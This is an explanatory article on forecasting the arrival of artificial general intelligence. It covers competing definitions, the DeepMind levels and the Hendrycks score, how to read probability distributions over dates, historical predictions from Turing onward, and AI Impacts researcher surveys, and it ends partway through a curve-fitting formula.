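# Forecasting When the First Artificial General Intelligence Will Arrive, and Scoring Those Forecasts

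## What counts as the first AGI, and how to read a forecast of its date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans on all intellectual tasks. For about seventy years, people have tried to predict when the first one will arrive. Today the forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and betting markets, a standing panel of experts, quantitative models, and the heads of AI companies. In 2026 the serious forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they have different events in mind, so a date means very little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

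The idea of AGI is older than the term, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. As the term spread from a small circle of researchers to the whole industry, its meaning changed. By some of the older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago, as George Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, but by others, current systems still lack essential faculties.

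### Why nobody can check the plain definition

A checkable forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when the question has come true. "Matches humans on all intellectual tasks" is too vague, first because it doesn't specify which humans. That choice matters because a machine could meet the least demanding standard years before the most demanding one. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a machine with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The strictest standard of the four is one of the definitions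 collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which requires a machine to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

A definition that requires "all tasks" is no easier to apply. Nobody can write out the full list, as Morris and colleagues concede, and taken literally, "all" would let one odd failure disqualify a system that does everything else. Workable definitions therefore require only some or most tasks, and somebody has to choose which. Some candidates also lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

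Whether a system matches a human also depends on its price and speed. A system that does an accountant's job for a thousand times the accountant's salary has matched a human in one sense, but not in the sense an employer cares about. Similarly, a program that fixes a bug in a minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, counts the conditions of access and effort among the hidden parameters in any phrase like "better than the average human".

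Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition includes physical ability. Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general but do not require it, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its measure of generality. A machine with perfect cognitive ability but no body would score 50% on that measure and could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

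It is also unclear what counts as one system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out unaided. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% when different surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A company also can't simply combine the achievements of several models and credit them to one system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence of what Astra can do than of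 what OpenAI can build.

That internal model was at work inside OpenAI while the public had only Astra, so a system can be built some time before it is demonstrated. It may be announced on yet another day, which raises the question of which date counts. Morris and colleagues would count a system as soon as it demonstrates the required performance, even if nobody uses it, because legal and social obstacles can delay use for reasons unrelated to ability. In practice, a forecast question that resolves on public evidence is about the date of the demonstration, and it would stay open if an AGI were kept secret.

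### What forecasters put in its place

Forecasters avoid these difficulties by replacing the plain definition with something narrower. There are five kinds of substitute, and each fails in a different way.

A forecast is easiest to resolve when it defines AGI as passing a fixed set of tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The two questions on general AI at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also rely on sets of tests. But AI may pass the tests before AGI arrives. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) recalls that leading models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra nearly completed it. ARC Prize had cautioned that even a full score would not prove AGI.

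AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about all tasks or all occupations. Its "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than the plain definition because it includes cost and physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues call a very similar concept "Replacement AI" and say that it may come before or after AGI, so by their definitions a survey date for HLMI is not a date for AGI.

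Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that can do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support the building of AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). Economic value gives a rough measure, but Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear market price, and a system earns nothing until somebody deploys it. The definition also doesn't specify whether to measure "most" work by hours, wages or number of jobs.

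When no test seems adequate, a named panel can settle the question later by agreeing on an answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has used this method. Judges can consider developments that a fixed list of criteria doesn't cover, but forecasters must then predict the judges' opinions as well as AI progress.

The last resort is to accept a developer's claim that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch of Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, followed with "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that OpenAI never officially declared that it had built AGI, and that Brockman's claim was about how people might one day look back on the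 moment. Australian specialists disputed even the talk of an era, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If a forecast had resolved on a developer's declaration, its forecasters would have argued over whether Brockman's statement counted.

The September episode also shows that facts alone settle little about whether AGI has arrived. Forrester, a consultancy, compared Astra with criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI was here, but barely. Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" for the same model. Aguilera Briones had already studied this kind of dispute more systematically, by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance.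 It did not hold under definitions based on human ability tests, levels of capability or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight, though the split between them is harder to dismiss.

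### The Google DeepMind levels

A yes-or-no definition gives a forecaster nothing to watch before the day arrives. Two groups have tried to measure the distance still to go. In 2023 Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid with performance (how well a system does a task) on one side and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well) on the other. They took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation. The grid, with their own example systems from that year, looks like this:

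| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
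| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were rated Emerging because they performed at that level on most tasks, although they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level.

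Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, while OpenAI's threshold of replacing labour is closer to Virtuoso. Two people forecasting "AGI" can therefore mean systems two levels apart on this ladder.

The grid has never been ready to use, because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark to go with it. They left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass, saying only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. Under their procedure, a tester can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To grant the level, testers should keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter. This is sensible, but a skeptic and an enthusiast can stop testing at different times.

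Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use their own scale with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticize the grid for classifying systems only as narrow or general.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the problem with a paper by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg. It divides cognition into ten faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The paper proposes giving private, independently checked tests to machines and a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The results would form a profile showing what percentage of the people a system beats on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample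 on every faculty, but one that fell below it on even one would probably struggle with some real work. This is still a plan, since many of the tests do not yet exist and the three profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models. They count a system as AGI when its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

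| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

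The zero for long-term memory storage is the most important entry. The tasks behind it are easy for people, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or the gist of a film seen last weekend. Neither model could store new experiences. Users partly made up for this by including very long texts in a model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another.

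A forecast extrapolated from the totals deserves very little trust. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But that line rests on only two models, and the area with the largest remaining gap had not improved at all.

There is also no official third point. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still uses the scores they published in 2025. The official scores on the best-known measure of the distance to AGI are thus more than a year old, while AI systems went from scoring about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it in six months. There are only hints about how a current model would do on memory. Forrester judged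 that Astra lost what it had learned while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games once the run ended.

Most of the criticism concerns how the ten scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for memory storage. It collects nine points toward AGI from speed alone, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because strong areas can hide weak ones. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 falls from 57% to zero, because one of its scores is zero. Burnell and colleagues worry instead that existing measures, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

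Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices, note that their examples are specific to English, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They advise readers to look at the scores for individual abilities as well as the total. Their battery also specifies tasks but leaves the grading to people, using the best tests available at the time, so two careful graders could give the same model different scores. A forecast question based on the battery would therefore have to specify who does the grading.

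### Reading a distribution over dates

Even when the event is clearly defined, a single forecast year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A full forecast assigns a probability to every possible year. It is usually presented as a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The curve never falls, and it ends at 100%, or lower if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

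Picture a forecaster at the end of 2026 who has ten tickets, each worth 10%, and writes a year on every one.

| Year | Probability of arrival in that year | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2032 | 10% | 50% |
| 2034 | 10% | 60% |
| 2038 | 10% | 70% |
| 2045 | 10% | 80% |
| 2060 | 10% | 90% |
| 2095 | 10% | 100% |

The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, here 2032. The quartiles are the dates at which that chance reaches 25% and 75%, here 2029 and 2045. The most likely year is 2029, the only one with two tickets, but the forecaster sees a 70% chance that AGI comes later. The mean of the ten years is 2042. A journalist could therefore honestly summarize this forecast as "AGI in 2029", "AGI in 2032" or "AGI in 2042".

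These numbers differ because the distribution has a long right tail. The event cannot happen before today, which limits how early it can come, but progress might stall for decades. The mean depends on how late the latest dates are, while the median does not. Changing the last ticket from 2095 to 2195 raises the mean by ten years, to 2052, and leaves the median unchanged. Changing it to "never" leaves the mean undefined, which is a good reason to report medians.

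Some forecasters leave out "never" and give a conditional date, which assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, or that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Removing the last ticket from the example changes its mean from 2042 to 2036. Conditional dates tend to be earlier for this reason, and a reader who misses the condition will think the predictions are bolder than they are.

The median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, three of the ten tickets are ruled out, and the median of the remaining seven is 2038. That is six years later than the original median, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about the remaining years. A median that keeps moving later may be a sign of bad forecasting, but a long-tailed forecast should move somewhat later when the early dates pass without AGI.

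Published forecasts often give only a few points on the probability curve. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey that put HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Remembering only the 2047 median leaves out both the 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and the 50% chance of arrival after 2047. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties about its rate widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for making decisions. For a government or company making plans, the probability of AGI by a particular year is often more useful.

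Calibration, one measure of how good forecasts are, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts, but the arrival of the first AGI is a single event.

Accuracy is how close the probabilities come to what happened, so an accurate forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who forecasts the long-run chance of rain every day may be well calibrated but much less accurate than someone who can tell which days will be wet.

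A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they truly believe. Under other rules, forecasters can expect a better score by exaggerating, for example by reporting 100% when they believe 70%, so a high score is poor evidence of good judgement.

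## Predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and how they fared

We can now check many early predictions about AI because their dates have passed. The oldest famous one, from Turing (1950), is also one of the most precise. Turing described an imitation game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

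By 2000, ordinary home computers had the storage Turing predicted, but no program could play the imitation game as well as he expected. In 2014, some people accepted a chatbot called Eugene Goostman as the first to pass a Turing test, but others disputed this (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). Rao (2026) reports in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two large language models have now convinced people that they were human. Turing was therefore right about what machines would do, but his date was at least fourteen years too early. He never claimed that such a machine would match humans on all intellectual tasks, which is much harder than fooling someone for five minutes.

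### The best-known dates

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, tracked down the original texts of many later predictions. The table lists the main ones, along with Turing's and two whose deadlines have not yet passed.

| Predictor | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | computers play the imitation game well | about 2000 | failed, came true later |
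| Herbert Simon, 1957 | a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | failed, came true in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | failed |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | failed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | within a generation | failed |
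| I. J. Good, 1970 | a machine far better than any human at all intellectual activities | 1984 to 2004 | failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Ray Kurzweil, by 2002 | a computer passes the Turing test | end of 2029 | open |

Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the most quoted of these predictions in 1960, though many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines can do every job, as long as the machines' advantage is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon himself predicted that machines would be technologically capable of any work, but that people would still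 do some of it for economic reasons. His technological prediction failed even though it was weaker than a prediction of HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people.

Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, changed his date several times. His 1959 date assumed that somebody would build the machine within a century, which he thought likely but not certain. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1965 he called such a machine "more probable than not" before 2000. That may have meant a probability only slightly above 50%, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecast.

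The most embarrassing prediction of the period may be fake. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser has good reasons to distrust the article, which misspells the name of the robot it describes and calls Turing "Ronald". Minsky's genuine statements were vaguer. In 1961 he said machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime, which no outcome could contradict. In 1967 he predicted that AI would be substantially solved within a generation. That is not an exact deadline, but a generation had passed by the late 1990s, and AI was nowhere near solved.

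The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware instead. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Hardware that fast arrived on time, but human-level AI did not. Such arguments work only if computing power is all that's missing, as *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) points out, and the people making them often don't show that it is.

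### A collection of 95 predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people enjoy repeating the silly ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a much broader collection, compiled by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

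Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a predictor gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess what some predictions meant. *AI timeline prediction data* gives the example of "during this century", which could be a range or a deadline. For a prediction made in 2000, the first reading gives a date of about 2050 and the second gives 2100.

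The predicted years were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. But 34 of the 95 predictors, or 36%, predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after they wrote. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, left out dates more than 75 years ahead and got 40% for a range of 15 to 25 years.

The cluster of predictions around twenty years ahead doesn't prove the cynical explanation, that researchers favor a date close enough to make their work sound important but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. A forecaster could honestly believe that AI, for as long as it hasn't arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and that forecaster's median would always be about twenty years away.

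Armstrong and Sotala became best known for a different finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else. In their count, 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert ones fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how the predictor had arrived at the date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but they took it to identify experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

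Their other argument against trusting experts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, as they do with repeated, similar tasks. Someone who predicts the arrival of AGI gets no such feedback.

### What changed when AI Impacts cleaned the data

Grace found the error after working with the same data at AI Impacts, whose *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version with 65 predictions. The group removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

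It also replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates. The first is the latest date by which a predictor implied AI would probably not have arrived, and the second is the earliest date by which they implied it probably would have. "AI in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "no AI by 2080" gives only the first. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

After Grace found the error, Armstrong sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the last gives AI Impacts' median "more likely than not" date for predictions made since 2000.

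| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The medians rest on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others, so the exact years mean little. Still, the figures suggest that these groups predict differently.

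The differences may arise partly because optimists choose the field. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in 2150, so a group of AGI researchers would lean toward early dates even if their work taught them nothing about timing. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this bias could make AGI researchers' predictions up to about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. It also notes that the AGI researchers may simply know more. Their median predicted date is still seven years away, so nobody can yet say whether they were too optimistic.

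People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish their predictions, since a warning about the next decade makes a better book than one about the next century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a subtler bias. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may have no reason to, so a later search will find only the earlier predictions. AI Impacts estimated the size of such effects by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. Survey respondents gave later dates, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

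The sample was still narrow after the data had been cleaned. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

### Whether later predictors repeated the early mistakes

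Armstrong and Sotala compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed, and found the two sets so similar that they suspected recent predictors of making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that every year, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. More of the ten-year predictions will have had time to fail, so the failed predictions will have shorter timelines on average than the full set. If the two sets look the same, the way people predict has probably changed.

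The share of predictors who expected AI within any given number of years differs by at most about 15 percentage points between predictions made before 2000 and those made after. This is only weak evidence that forecasting habits stayed constant, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. However, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, which would have had under a 2% chance of happening if early and late predictors thought alike.

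Those six pioneers were not typical of their own time. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022, so only those who chose more than 50 could still be right. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* warns that little is known about how the poll was run, but it does suggest that the field's reputation for wild optimism comes from a few people who were unusually keen to publish.

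### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Another common suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She is said to have found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) turned this into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept Maes's data.

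The strict version of the law, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with their predicted waits. If the law held, sixty-year-olds would predict much shorter waits than thirty-year-olds, but the correlation was practically zero (−0.017).

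Kelly's looser wording is harder to refute but less interesting, because a thirty-year-old who expects AI in 25 years is predicting it within their own lifetime whether or not they fear death. Wishful thinking may influence predictions of mind uploading more, since uploading would offer a more direct escape from death.

### The Kapor and Kurzweil bet

Most of these predictors never specified who would decide whether they had been right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, did so in 2002, when Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000. The winner's chosen charity receives the money, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation for Kapor and the Kurzweil Foundation for Kurzweil. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the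 bet.

Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men had to supply them. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives their rules. Each side has one seat on a committee of three, and the third member should hold a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and the three human contestants by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of questioning.

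To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three human contestants. This test is far harder than Turing's, which gave an average questioner five minutes.

The rules are still open to dispute. They require at least three rounds of interviews but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. They also exclude judges and contestants whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, even external computers. That condition was easier to interpret in 2002 than it is now.

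The bet also reveals little about how confident each man was. All bets on the site are at even odds, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, so the terms suggest only that each man thought he would probably win. Kurzweil could have accepted these terms whether he was 55% or 99% sure.

As of early December 2026, there is no report that the bet has been settled. Kurzweil refused to count Eugene Goostman in 2014 and expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass. The result Rao reported in June 2026 doesn't settle it either, because only a test under the committee's rules can. In September, Kurzweil still stood by his date of around 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. The rules let him call for a test before then if he provides or raises the money for it.

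## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

A collection of published predictions leaves out people who never published their opinions. A survey reduces this problem by putting the same questions to everyone in a defined group. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run it four times, each time writing to people who had published at leading AI conferences.

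The latest survey, from December 2024, is reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* (2026). The 2023 survey had more respondents and is the easiest to check because its data and code are public. Its respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the dates were 2037 and 2116.

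| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An older survey gave similar dates for an easier milestone. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They defined the term as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than AI Impacts later used for the same term.

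### Two questions that ought to have nearly the same answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL applies the same standard to jobs and is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable". For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

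Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it's hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. FAOL should therefore come before HLMI or soon after it, but respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't due to one unusual sample.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know what caused the 69-year gap. They point out that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which makes 2047 a conditional date. But this could explain the gap only if many respondents thought a major disruption was likely. Some respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as excluding it, or answered the FAOL question in terms of adoption despite being told not to.

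The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

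The later date isn't necessarily more accurate. Respondents who thought about particular jobs may have come up with more obstacles without being any better at judging how long those obstacles would last. When asked which jobs would be automated last, they most often named computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI has since made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics.

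Whatever the cause, neither 2047 nor 2116 can be taken alone as the date AI researchers believe in. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI result had received far more press coverage than the FAOL result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, cites the 69-year gap as evidence of how much wording matters, but mistakenly gives HLMI its older definition, which is about performing most professions at least as well as a typical human. With that definition the gap would be much less surprising, because most professions could be automated decades before the last one.

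### Naming the year or naming the probability

The other wording effect comes from the form of the answer. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability of arrival within each. Both groups were giving points on a curve of probability over time, so the wording should have made no difference.

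| HLMI question, 2023 | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Half the respondents had to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their median answer was 20 years away. The other half had to give the probability that HLMI would arrive within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. When Grace and colleagues combined all the answers within each half, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in one half and 34 years (2057) in the other.

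The earlier surveys showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The published forecast of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups whose forecasts differ by 17 years only because they filled in different forms.

People with a firm view about 2043 would give the same answer on either form. The size of the effect suggests that many respondents had no such view and worked one out on the spot, influenced by the numbers in the question. The absolute dates are therefore unreliable. Changes between editions are more trustworthy, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and any distortion from the wording should be about the same each time.

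### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, and AI Impacts has to turn thousands of these triples into one forecast. It starts by drawing a smooth curve through each person's points, using a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve. The shape, k, controls how the probability rises and tails off, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve over more or fewer years. The probability density at t years from now is

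f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where the bottom line is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Adding up the density from now until year t gives F(t), the chance that the event has happened by then. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

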